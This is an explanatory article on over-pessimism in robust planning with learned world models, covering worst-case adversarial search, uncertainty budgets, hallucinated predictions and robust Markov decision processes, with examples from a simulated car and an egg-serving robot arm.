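# Over-pessimism in robust planning: when imagined worst cases become implausible and reduce task success

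## Planning against the worst case in a learned model

In robust planning, an agent facing uncertainty judges each action by the worst outcome it could lead to and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Engineers have long planned this way when they can write down the physics and put bounds on what they don't know, such as the strength of the wind. More recently, roboticists have tried it inside learned models, which predict the future from camera images and contain no explicit physics. The search for the worst outcome can then turn up events that could never happen, leading the robot to refuse safe actions. Over-pessimism is caution that comes from counting impossible or very unlikely outcomes and makes the robot less likely to succeed at its task.

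Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, work with a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may deliver the egg or flip it over, depending on factors the cameras do not measure, such as the oil on the spatula. The robot has to account for the oil to avoid flipping some eggs, but if it also plans for implausible outcomes, such as an egg leaping off a level spatula, it will never serve one.

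### World models and imagined rollouts

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's observations and actions. In the survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace an early form of the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit later work by Ha and Schmidhuber with making the idea influential in deep learning, partly because it showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own networks.

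The robust planners discussed here need two parts of such a model. An encoder compresses recent observations into a latent state, a compact vector of numbers that represents the situation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses 544 numbers for a simulated car. A transition model takes the latent state $z$ and an action $a$ and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state, written $f_z(z' \mid z, a)$. It returns a distribution because one action can have several results. Many models also have a decoder, which turns latent states back into images so people can see the predictions.

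The model trains on recorded observations, the actions taken, and the observations that followed. The encoder turns each following observation into a latent state, and training pulls the transition model's prediction towards that state. If an oily spatula flips the egg in some recordings but not in others, the predicted distribution has to spread out to cover both results. Seo and Bajcsy use this spread to stand in for a disturbance that no sensor measured.

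An imagined rollout is a sequence of future states that the world model predicts for a sequence of actions. The program draws a next state from the distribution, feeds it back in with the next action, and repeats. Errors can build up because each prediction starts from the last one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore start every rollout from a real recorded observation and stop after 25 steps, so that the rollout does not drift too far out of distribution (OOD), meaning into states unlike the model's training data. The nominal prediction is the model's output when nothing pushes it towards good or bad outcomes.

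### The worst-case objective

In its textbook form, robust planning solves

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \max_{d \in D} \; J(s'), \qquad \text{where } s' = f(s, a, d).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action and $d$ a disturbance. The function $f$ gives the resulting state $s'$, and $J$ gives the cost of $s'$. For each action, the inner maximum finds the disturbance that makes the cost highest. The outer minimum then picks the action whose highest cost is lowest. This amounts to a game in which an opponent moves second, after seeing the robot's action. The opponent, usually called the adversary, is only a part of the algorithm.

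With known physics an engineer writes down $D$ directly, for instance as all winds below a certain speed. A latent state has no coordinate for oil or wind, so there is nothing to put a bound on. Seo and Bajcsy get around this by letting the adversary alter the prediction itself:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \max_{f_z^d \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f_z^d}\,[J(z')].$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{F}(z,a)$ contains the predictions from which the adversary may choose, and it largely determines how cautious the robot will be. The planner has no robustness if the set contains only the nominal prediction, but if it contains every conceivable prediction, every action looks fatal and the planner has no basis for choosing one.

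### A car with unreliable steering

Seo and Bajcsy test their ideas on a simulated car simple enough that the right answer can be computed. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s. Every 0.05 seconds the controller sets a turn rate between −1.25 and 1.25 radians per second, so in one step the car advances 5 cm and turns by at most 3.6 degrees. The car fails if it enters a disc of radius 0.25 m at the centre of the arena. The world model receives 128 × 128 pixel images of the scene but not the true coordinates.

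One of two disturbances affects the car, and the controller can observe neither. The steering flip can reverse the sign of the turn command at any step, so that a command to turn right turns the car left. The position push shifts the car along each axis at up to 0.3 m/s, or 1.5 cm per step.

Under the steering flip, driving straight is the best choice in the worst case because it leaves the adversary no turn command to reverse. Suppose a small change of heading changes the car's safety at a rate $g$. A turn command $a$ then contributes $g\,\delta a$ to safety, where the adversary chooses $\delta$ to be $+1$ or $-1$. The adversary always picks the sign that makes this contribution $-|g a|$, so the best the controller can get is zero, with $a = 0$.

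Suppose a car is 1 m short of the disc's centre, on a line that will pass 0.35 m to one side of it. Going straight clears the disc by 10 cm, and no sequence of steering flips can change that. But suppose the uncertainty set also contains a prediction in which the car veers towards the centre with the wheel straight, which nothing in the car or its disturbance could cause. The inner maximum selects this prediction because it has the highest cost, so the planner treats the safe action as a crash.

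The position push gives a different result from the steering flip. A steady push of 0.3 m/s towards the disc moves the car 24 cm sideways in 0.8 seconds, far enough to put it inside. An imagined future in which the car drifts off its line into the disc is therefore a sound warning under the position push but an error under the steering flip, and we can't tell which it is without knowing the disturbance.

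### Safety values, filters and candidate plans

Failure often becomes certain well before it becomes visible. In the robot experiments of Nakamura and colleagues, an arm lifts an open bag of sweets. If it yanks the bottom of the bag up too fast, there is a moment when nothing has spilled yet and no later movement can prevent the spill. A safety value is a score of how far a state is from unavoidable failure, with zero or below meaning unsafe. A recursion defines it:

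$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f_z(\cdot \mid z,a)}\,[V(z')]\Big\}.$$

The term $\ell(z)$ is the failure margin, which is positive if the present state is acceptable and zero or negative if it has already failed. Since nobody can write a formula for "spilled", Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on labelled images to supply the margin. The other term is the best future value that any action can achieve, and the state's safety value is the lower of the two. A state therefore gets a low value if it has already failed or if every action leads to a failed state, and the recursion extends this backwards to every state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car 30 cm from the disc's centre and pointing straight at it is 5 cm outside the disc, so its margin is positive, but its safety value is negative because it cannot turn fast enough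 to avoid the disc.

The robust version puts the adversary inside the recursion:

$$V_{\text{rob}}(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \min_{f_z^d \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f_z^d}\,[V_{\text{rob}}(z')]\Big\}.$$

The adversary now minimises the safety value, because a low value is the bad outcome. Nobody can solve either equation exactly with hundreds of latent dimensions, so researchers train neural networks on imagined rollouts to approximate the solutions.

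A safety filter uses the safety value to check each action proposed by the task policy, the controller that performs the task. If the resulting value is above zero, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback action, the one that keeps the safety value highest. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter, which used only nominal predictions, cut safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation.

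Sample-and-verify uses no fallback. The task policy generates several candidate action sequences, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. On their real arm, Seo and Bajcsy compare eight candidates, each with 16 actions that take about a second in total. A filter depends on whether a value is above or below zero, so an error that lowers every value by the same amount can make it unusable. That error would not affect candidate selection, which uses only the ranking, but selection fails when pessimism makes all the candidates look equally bad.

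A false alarm is a safe state or action judged unsafe, and a missed danger is an unsafe one judged safe. Papers usually report these errors as the share of safe states that are flagged and the share of unsafe states that are not.

### Why planners want pessimism at all

Nominal predictions lean towards optimism partly because the nominal safety value is an expectation over next states, so good outcomes dilute the bad ones. Seo and Bajcsy measured the effect by comparing a nominal filter with the exact solution on a grid of car states. The filter missed 13.0% of the dangerous states under the steering flip and 33.7% under the position push. Its false alarm rates were only 0.6% and zero, which leaves plenty of room for more caution.

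The other reason is that recordings for robot learning consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn that tasks end well without learning that the ending depends on the action. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias, the tendency to predict success for actions that should fail. They took action sequences that work, altered them to fail in six ways, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, and scored how often each model showed the failure, with 100 meaning always. Nine of the twelve model configurations scored below 50. The lowest, at 12.8, showed success for nearly nine in ten actions that should have failed, and the highest scored 87.2.

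Further training on successful demonstrations made the problem worse for DreamDojo, a robot world model with two billion parameters. Its task completion rose from 14.0 to 92.0 when the actions were sound, but its failure score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Part of that drop may only mean that the model had become better at depicting success of any kind. The version with 14 billion parameters had an even lower failure score, 12.8, both before and after that training.

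In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed action sequences to verify that they failed. On LIBERO-Goal, a suite of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a released model gave success-like values to about 79% of 484 action sequences that had failed when run. Retraining on verified failures and on altered sequences that still succeeded reduced this to 30–43%, depending on the training run. In tests with a physical arm and a cup, 65 of 71 real failures received success-like predictions. That count comes from an automatic measure of image similarity, which seems to overcount successes. On a separate set of 15 failures, it classified 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of human raters saw success in only eight.

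World models used to evaluate robot policies show a related fault. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's true success rate differs sharply, for instance because a bottle stands at a different angle. Seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning the bottle by 20 degrees cut the true success rate from 100% to zero. Two models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, and the other five predicted no change or an improvement. This is insensitivity more than optimism, but it can also make a robot seem ready when it is not. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed completed grasps where the real ones had failed, and its success-rate estimates were off by an average of 12.92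 percentage points. Training on altered actions cut the error to 7.08 points.

Learned models tend to be optimistic, but not always. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model built to represent failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The model clearly separated good policies from bad, though a correlation that high is possible even if every estimate is somewhat too high.

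A worst-case search directly addresses the problem with averaging, because it looks for the bad outcome that the mean hides. It helps much less when the training data is one-sided. Seo and Bajcsy concede that their adversary cannot recover outcomes that the world model never learned to represent, so if the model has seen no flipped eggs, the search may not find any.

### How far a prediction has moved, and how far is too far

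To keep the adversary within bounds, a planner needs a measure of how much it has altered a prediction. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an altered distribution $p$ and a nominal distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as $p$ puts more weight where $q$ has little. It is asymmetric, so the order of the two matters. If the model gives even odds that the car's steering will flip, an adversary that makes the flip certain produces a divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Making a one-in-a-million event certain produces a divergence of about 13.8. A limit of 1 would therefore let the adversary make the flip certain but not the one-in-a-million event. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their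 centres, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a shift of three gives 4.5. The limit can exclude impossible events only if the model gives them low odds, which learned models often fail to do.

Conformal calibration offers a way to set the budget from data. It fixes a threshold from held-out examples so that a stated error rate holds if new data resemble the held-out data. The recipe is short. Compute a score for each of $n$ held-out examples, choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take as the threshold the one in position

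$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

With 99 scores and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it does not exceed the threshold. Seo and Bajcsy define the score as the KL divergence between the encoding of what actually came next and the model's prediction, and the threshold becomes the adversary's budget in their method, LUCID.

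The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples. With 99 independent scores, the true coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 90% is also an average over situations, so the threshold may be too tight in some and too loose in others. The guarantee no longer holds when new data stop resembling the calibration data, which is a concern here because the adversary is designed to push predictions away from the ordinary.

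### Over-pessimism and justified caution

Justified caution also reduces task success. A car under the position push should keep its distance from the disc even though most pushes will be mild or point the other way, and it will take longer routes as a result. Lower performance therefore doesn't prove over-pessimism. Caution is justified if the outcome the planner refuses to risk could really happen. The "hardly could" in the definition leaves some cases unclear, since a strict worst-case planner gives a remote possibility inside its uncertainty set the same weight as a likely one. Someone has to choose which remote possibilities to exclude, for example by setting an error rate of 1% or 10%.

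A high false alarm rate doesn't prove that an adversary is the cause, because a model can raise false alarms without one. On LIBERO-10, a suite of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the released model gave success-like values to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also labelled more than 99% of successful sequences as failures. It rated nearly everything low, so its ratings barely separated success from failure. A planner built on this model would reject good actions, and restraining an adversary would not help.

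To show that a planner is over-pessimistic, one has to trace its false alarms to imagined outcomes that the real system could not produce. This is possible for the simulated car, because the true dynamics are available for comparison, but nobody has a full list of what could happen to an egg on an oily spatula. Methods use proxies for plausibility, such as closeness to the training data or to the nominal prediction. Seo and Bajcsy say their own constraints are only proxies, which can still allow impossible failures or exclude real ones.

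## Why the search for a worst case finds impossible ones

A planner can judge an imagined outcome by its distance from the nominal prediction or by the probability the world model assigns it, but neither measure guarantees that the outcome is possible. The adversary makes this worse because it searches for futures with low safety values, and an error that makes a future look dangerous lowers that value just as a real danger does.

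### Nearby latent states can show impossible events

Training teaches an encoder to keep information that helps reconstruct the images and predict what comes next. It does not make the distance between two latent states reflect whether the real system can get from one to the other. Seo and Bajcsy therefore warn that a latent state close to the nominal prediction may represent an outcome that cannot happen. Outcomes that can happen may also lie far from the prediction. For example, a little oil may determine whether an egg ends up flipped or served, even though the two results look nothing alike.

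The simulated car can shift 1.5 cm sideways in one step under the position push but not under the steering flip. The image looks the same in both cases, so no distance computed from images alone can distinguish them.

A total distance also doesn't show where the change is. Suppose a latent state has 100 coordinates and the model is ordinarily wrong by 0.3 standard deviations in each. The total distance is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$ standard deviations. If one coordinate is wrong by 3 and the rest are exact, the distance is the same, and so is the KL divergence of 4.5. A budget wide enough for ordinary errors therefore also permits one large change, perhaps in the coordinate that records whether the egg is on the spatula. *MEND* (2026), a method for finding and correcting a model's false predictions, uses a grid of latent states, each describing a patch of the image. It finds that the errors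 in these predictions are local and become more concentrated as they grow. If the egg fills 5 of 100 cells, averaging a score over the grid divides the contribution of an error in the egg by 20.

### Impossible outcomes can be likely under the model

A full turn command changes the car's heading by 3.6 degrees, and a steering flip turns it 3.6 degrees the other way. If each happens half the time, the best-fitting bell curve is centred at zero with a standard deviation of 3.6 degrees. Its density at the centre is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times its density at either real outcome, so the curve peaks at no turn at all, which cannot occur. Seo and Bajcsy's car model also predicts with bell curves, but in learned coordinates, where the numbers would differ.

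This error does little harm because the false outcome lies between two real ones. But training always raises the probability of recorded outcomes, and lowers the probability of others only because probabilities must sum to one. Where there are few recordings, the shape of the network largely determines which outcomes get the remaining probability.

Researchers call the resulting false predictions hallucinations. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and looked for the places where its predictions left the true dynamics. They found three kinds of failure:

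- The encoder misreads the scene before any prediction starts. Shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The prediction ignores the action. Swapping in actions from other recordings then barely changes the model's error.
- A rollout drifts into an impossible event, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

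All three were concentrated in regions with little recorded data, especially at the edges of the range of states in the data. Hansen and Wang also built three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the final steps of computing it, and the third compares predictions made from different random seeds. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the rollout had a magnitude of about 0.80.

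Balancing the training data across tasks helped a little. The 20 tasks with the longest recordings supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the shortest only 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang sampled tasks equally instead of frames. This improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on a pixel-level measure of image quality. Collecting new data helped far more. On ten unseen tasks, the model's rollouts were at first 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories per task, steering towards states where a warning signal was high. After retraining on them, the rollouts were 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame, and the score for planning with the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325. With expert or human-play data, the planning score reached 0.362.

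Better images did not always lead to better plans. Data from random actions improved the rollouts almost as much by the same measure, but the planning score was 0.228, lower than the model scored with no new data. With only three test episodes per task, some of these differences may be noise. All the experiments were in simulation, and they tested the warning signals on ordinary sequences, not on futures that an adversary had selected.

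### A search for low values selects the model's errors

Even a model that is right on average gives pessimistic answers when a search keeps only its lowest estimate. Suppose the adversary compares $N$ imagined futures for one action, all with the same true safety value $v$. The estimate for future $i$ is $v + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The lowest estimate then averages

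$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i (v+\varepsilon_i)\Big] = v - s\,m_N, \qquad m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in people who pick the option with the highest estimated value and are then, on average, disappointed. They give 1.54 for ten options, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 the integral gives about 3.2.

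Suppose the car's planned action is safe and clears the disc by 10 cm, and the model's estimates of that clearance have a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| Futures compared | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate | Average lowest clearance | Chance that the safe action looks unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 cm | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 $s$ | 2.3 cm | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 $s$ | −2.5 cm | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 $s$ | −6.2 cm | nearly 100% |

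The car and the model are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

When true values differ more, the search is more likely to find a future that really is worse, and less of the result is error. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the bias for three options with evenly spaced true values is 0.85 $s$ when the values are equal, 0.54 $s$ when they are one $s$ apart (the original paper gave 0.22 $s$), and 0.07 $s$ when they are three $s$ apart. The bias is the same size in a search for the lowest value, so the distortion is greatest for actions with no especially bad outcome, which are the ones a robot ought to take. Driving straight under the steering flip is the extreme case, because it has only one real future and any difference among the imagined ones is error.

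The bias can occur even when the true values differ. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also works with the signs reversed. The lowest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for the truly worst future, and that estimate is right on average. The search therefore returns, on average, a value at or below the true worst case.

The table overstates the bias because it assumes independent errors. Futures imagined by one model share many of its errors, and a shared error shifts all the estimates equally, so it doesn't affect which is lowest. If 75% of the error variance is shared, the bias halves, to 1.25 $s$ for 100 futures. An optimistic model also offsets some of the bias. If its estimates are too high by one $s$ on average, the lowest of ten independent estimates is still about 0.5 $s$ too low.

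Uneven errors have the opposite effect. Suppose 90 futures resemble the training data and have typical errors of 2 cm, while ten do not and have typical errors of 10 cm. The lowest of the 90 will average about 5 cm too low and the lowest of the ten about 15 cm too low, so the search will usually pick one of the ten as the worst case. If errors are largest where data are thin, as Hansen and Wang found, a search for low values will tend to select unfamiliar states even though its objective has no term for them.

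The robot picks the action with the best worst-case estimate, which offsets only part of this error. With eight equally safe actions and 100 independent futures for each, that estimate is still about 2 $s$ too low.

Seo and Bajcsy tested a filter that draws ten possible next states at each step and keeps the least safe. It wrongly flagged 5.7% of safe car states as unsafe under the steering flip and 16.2% under the position push, compared with 0.6% and 0% for the nominal filter. It also missed far fewer dangers than the nominal filter, at 2.6% and 1.7%. Because the filter repeats its choice at every step, these figures do not isolate the bias of a single search.

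### Gradient search reaches further than sampling

A program that samples possible futures can compare only the ones it draws, and extreme draws are rare. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate that the largest of 500 standard normal draws averages 3.04 and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.85, so drawing twenty times as many samples raises the average maximum by less than one standard deviation.

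Gradient search does not wait for a rare draw. Because the world model and the safety value are both neural networks, a program can calculate which small change to the predicted latent state lowers the value fastest, make that change, and repeat. If $g$ is the slope of the value, in units of the model's own standard deviations, the worst shift $\delta$ of length at most $r$ gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big(V + g^{\top}\delta\big) = V - r\,\|g\|.$$

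The lowest of $N$ random draws averages $V - m_N\|g\|$. A gradient search allowed to move three standard deviations therefore goes about as far as the worst of 500 draws, and one allowed to move six goes about as far as the worst of nearly a billion. These figures assume a constant slope, which real networks don't have, but they show why a budget that is harmless with ten samples may do harm with gradient search.

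The gradient reflects both real and false sensitivities. Seo and Bajcsy use gradients because a handful of samples can miss a real but rare danger, particularly in a latent space with many dimensions. Their search needs explicit limits because gradients can also lead it to false dangers. Without its out-of-distribution limit, the search flagged 38% of safe car states as unsafe under the steering flip.

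### Optimistic planners exploit the same errors

An ordinary planner searches over actions for the lowest predicted cost, so it favours actions whose cost the model underestimates. Outside robotics, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers that use data to choose policies and found that all but two estimated the benefits with a model-based method that this effect makes too optimistic.

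Seo and Bajcsy produced both errors with one car model. They reversed the adversary to raise the safety value, and used the car without steering flips as the reference for correct answers. Without an out-of-distribution limit, the reversed search misclassified 31.8% of unsafe states as safe because it included escapes that the car could not make. The limit reduced this to 5.9%.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tracked the optimistic error as a search progressed. An adversarial example is an image that an optimiser has altered until a classifier mislabels it. In their example, a classifier gives a mosaic of coloured blocks a 99% probability of being a tabby cat. They tested whether plans go wrong in the same way, using released world models and the cross-entropy method. This method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and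 draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Because each round starts from the best sequences of the last, the search can move much further than a single batch of samples.

In a task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues tested the current plan in the simulator after every planning iteration, on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan at iteration 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some earlier plan had solved. Errors in the predicted cost increasingly determined which plan the planner chose. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to the true cost, but at iteration 20 only 44% did.

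One fault in the training data caused much of the trouble on Wall. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, so the model underestimated how far actions would move the agent. After retraining on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded on 82% of the problems. The fault had not caused an unusual validation error. Wall is also one of the worst cases. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. Replanning also helps. The standard Wall procedure stops each search after ten iterations, and success reached 88% once the agent could make a second plan.

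Gradient search can fail where sampling does not. On a maze task called PointMaze, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, found that gradient planning reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. With the cross-entropy method, which uses sampling, there was almost no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues likewise found no lost problems for the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, but their Wall result shows that sampling can fail too.

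Agrawal and colleagues' results also suggest that hallucination depends on how the model responds to small changes in its input, as well as on which situations it has seen. They ran the gradient planner's action sequences in a simulator and retrained the world model on the true results. This should have filled the gaps that the planner was exploiting, but gradient planning did not improve. They also trained the model on recorded examples with small changes to the latent states and actions, chosen to increase the model's error. Gradient planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

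Checking whether a predicted future looks familiar does not reliably expose a bad plan. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from successful ones by how far the last predicted state lay from the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, this check scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on a task with a cube. The best of their other novelty measures reached 0.63. The model predicted an ordinary-looking arrival at the goal for plans that would not get there. Hansen and Wang's signals did much better, but on ordinary sequences that no optimiser had selected.

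Tian and colleagues had more success with a check on the actions. A small network estimates which actions produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions. This raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining the world model. A pessimistic planner could not use this check unchanged, because under the steering flip a right turn that ends up going left is a real outcome, and the check would penalise it as a mismatch.

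### An unfamiliar state may be a real danger

Excluding everything unlike the training data is risky because the data may lack real hazards. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower. Most ways the tower can fall will never appear in a robot's recordings. They also describe a car model whose training data had no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When an imagined rollout drove the car into that region, the model instantly moved it to a safe place.

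Their filter therefore treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings, and a transition counts as unfamiliar when their predictions strongly disagree. Seo and Bajcsy's later method forbids the adversary to use unfamiliar states. The two rules don't conflict, because the filter checks whether the data cover the robot's present state and action, while the later method checks whether the imagined result resembles the data. A robot has good reason to be careful in a situation it has no data on. But if the situation and action are well recorded and only the imagined result is new, the recordings are evidence against that result.

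The more recordings there are without a given outcome, the stronger the evidence against it. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Three thousand recordings of a level spatula with no leaping egg would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, that the egg leaps more often than about once in 1,000 tries. They would not rule out a one-in-a-million leap, and they would be little evidence about a spatula coated with something absent from every recording.

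A check on the imagined state alone can also miss impossible transitions. The simulated car's training data include crashes, so states with the car inside the disc are familiar. If the adversary moves the car there from a metre away, the resulting state passes a familiarity test even though the jump is impossible. Seo and colleagues point out that world models often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking predictions, so they measure disagreement about the whole transition.

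The model alone doesn't show whether an outcome missing from the data is impossible or just unrecorded. If eggs never leap from a level spatula in one kitchen, and occasionally do in another but never while the robot is recording, both kitchens produce the same data and therefore the same model. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as the laws of motion, or more trials. When the outcome is dangerous, more trials risk the damage the robot is supposed to avoid.

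## How worst cases at each step add up over a plan

A sequence of disturbances can be nearly impossible even if each one could easily happen on its own. A single steering error is ordinary, for example, but a long run of them may never occur. The robust safety recursion does not account for this, because it lets the adversary choose from the whole uncertainty set at every step, whatever it chose before.

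### Ten steering flips in a row

Suppose the simulated car's steering flips with probability 0.2 at each step, independently. The probability of ten flips in a row, which take half a second, is $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million. A step-wise worst case still allows this sequence because each flip is possible on its own. If the controller commands a full right turn for those ten steps, the car turns 21 degrees right on average, with a standard deviation of 9 degrees, but in the step-wise worst case it turns 36 degrees left.

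Limiting the KL divergence at each step doesn't prevent this. Making one flip certain produces a divergence of $\log 5$, about 1.6. Divergences at successive steps add up, so ten certain flips produce a total of about 16, the logarithm of 10 million. A limit of 1.7 per step would allow all ten. Seo and Bajcsy limit the divergence at each step but not the total. They also calibrate the limit to the largest deviation in each recorded trajectory, so the adversary may deviate at every step by an amount that a real trajectory reaches only once.

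### Two seconds of sideways push

The position push moves the car by at most $b = 1.5$ cm along each axis per step, so over $n$ steps the car can drift at most $nb$ in one direction along an axis. If the pushes are independent and uniform between $-b$ and $b$, the drift has a standard deviation of $b\sqrt{n/3}$. For 40 steps, or two seconds, the worst case is 60 cm and the standard deviation is about 5.5 cm. A margin of 17 cm would cover the final drift towards the disc 99.9% of the time. The worst case is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations from the mean, or about 11 for 40 steps, so it becomes less realistic as the plan gets longer.

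This depends on the pushes being independent. If the wind is steady, with its speed drawn once from the same range, the standard deviation after two seconds is 35 cm, and a drift of 60 cm requires only the strongest wind. The step-wise worst case is then reasonable for a car driving straight past the disc. If the car changes sides, the worst case becomes unrealistic for a different reason, because the adversary can reverse the wind to follow the car, which a steady wind wouldn't do.

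### The car benchmark uses the same worst case

Seo and Bajcsy score their filters against an exact solution on a grid that also assumes the worst disturbance at every step. For example, a car might be 2 m from the disc's centre and aimed straight at it, with steering that flips one time in five. If the controller keeps commanding a right turn, the car on average follows a circle of radius 1.3 m, which clears the disc by about 80 cm. It hits the disc less than 1% of the time.

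The exact solution nevertheless counts this car as certain to crash, because the adversary sees each command before choosing and can reverse every turn that would take the car off its collision course. If a filter labeled this state safe, the benchmark would record a missed danger. Its false alarm rates therefore don't count any caution that the exact solution shares. A filter could have no false alarms on this benchmark and still block actions that would succeed more than 99% of the time.

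### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A robust Markov decision process leaves those probabilities uncertain and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

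Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ a full table of transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}$ the uncertainty set, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s, and they classify uncertainty sets by how the adversary's choices depend on one another:

- In an **(s,a)-rectangular** set, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action. In effect it sees the action before choosing. Formally, $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.
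- In an **s-rectangular** set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but it must settle the results of all the actions there together, before it sees which one the agent takes. Formally, $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$.
- In a **coupled** set, a choice in one state restricts the choices in others. An unknown friction coefficient that affects every state produces a coupled set.

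*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. An adversary decides which action leads to the state worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the adversary's choice would earn 4.74.

| What the adversary may do | Return the agent can guarantee |
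|---|---|
| Make either action bad after seeing it | 0 |
| Pick the good action afresh on each visit, without seeing the agent's choice | 2.37 |
| Pick the good action once, for all visits | 4.29 |

In the second case the agent can do no better than choose at random. In the third it chooses at random once, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. A robot could similarly tilt the spatula slightly to find out how slippery it is. A planner that lets the adversary change the friction afterwards assigns no value to such a test.

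### Why planners accept rectangular sets

Rectangular sets are popular because they let a program work out values one state at a time. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case value $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big).$$

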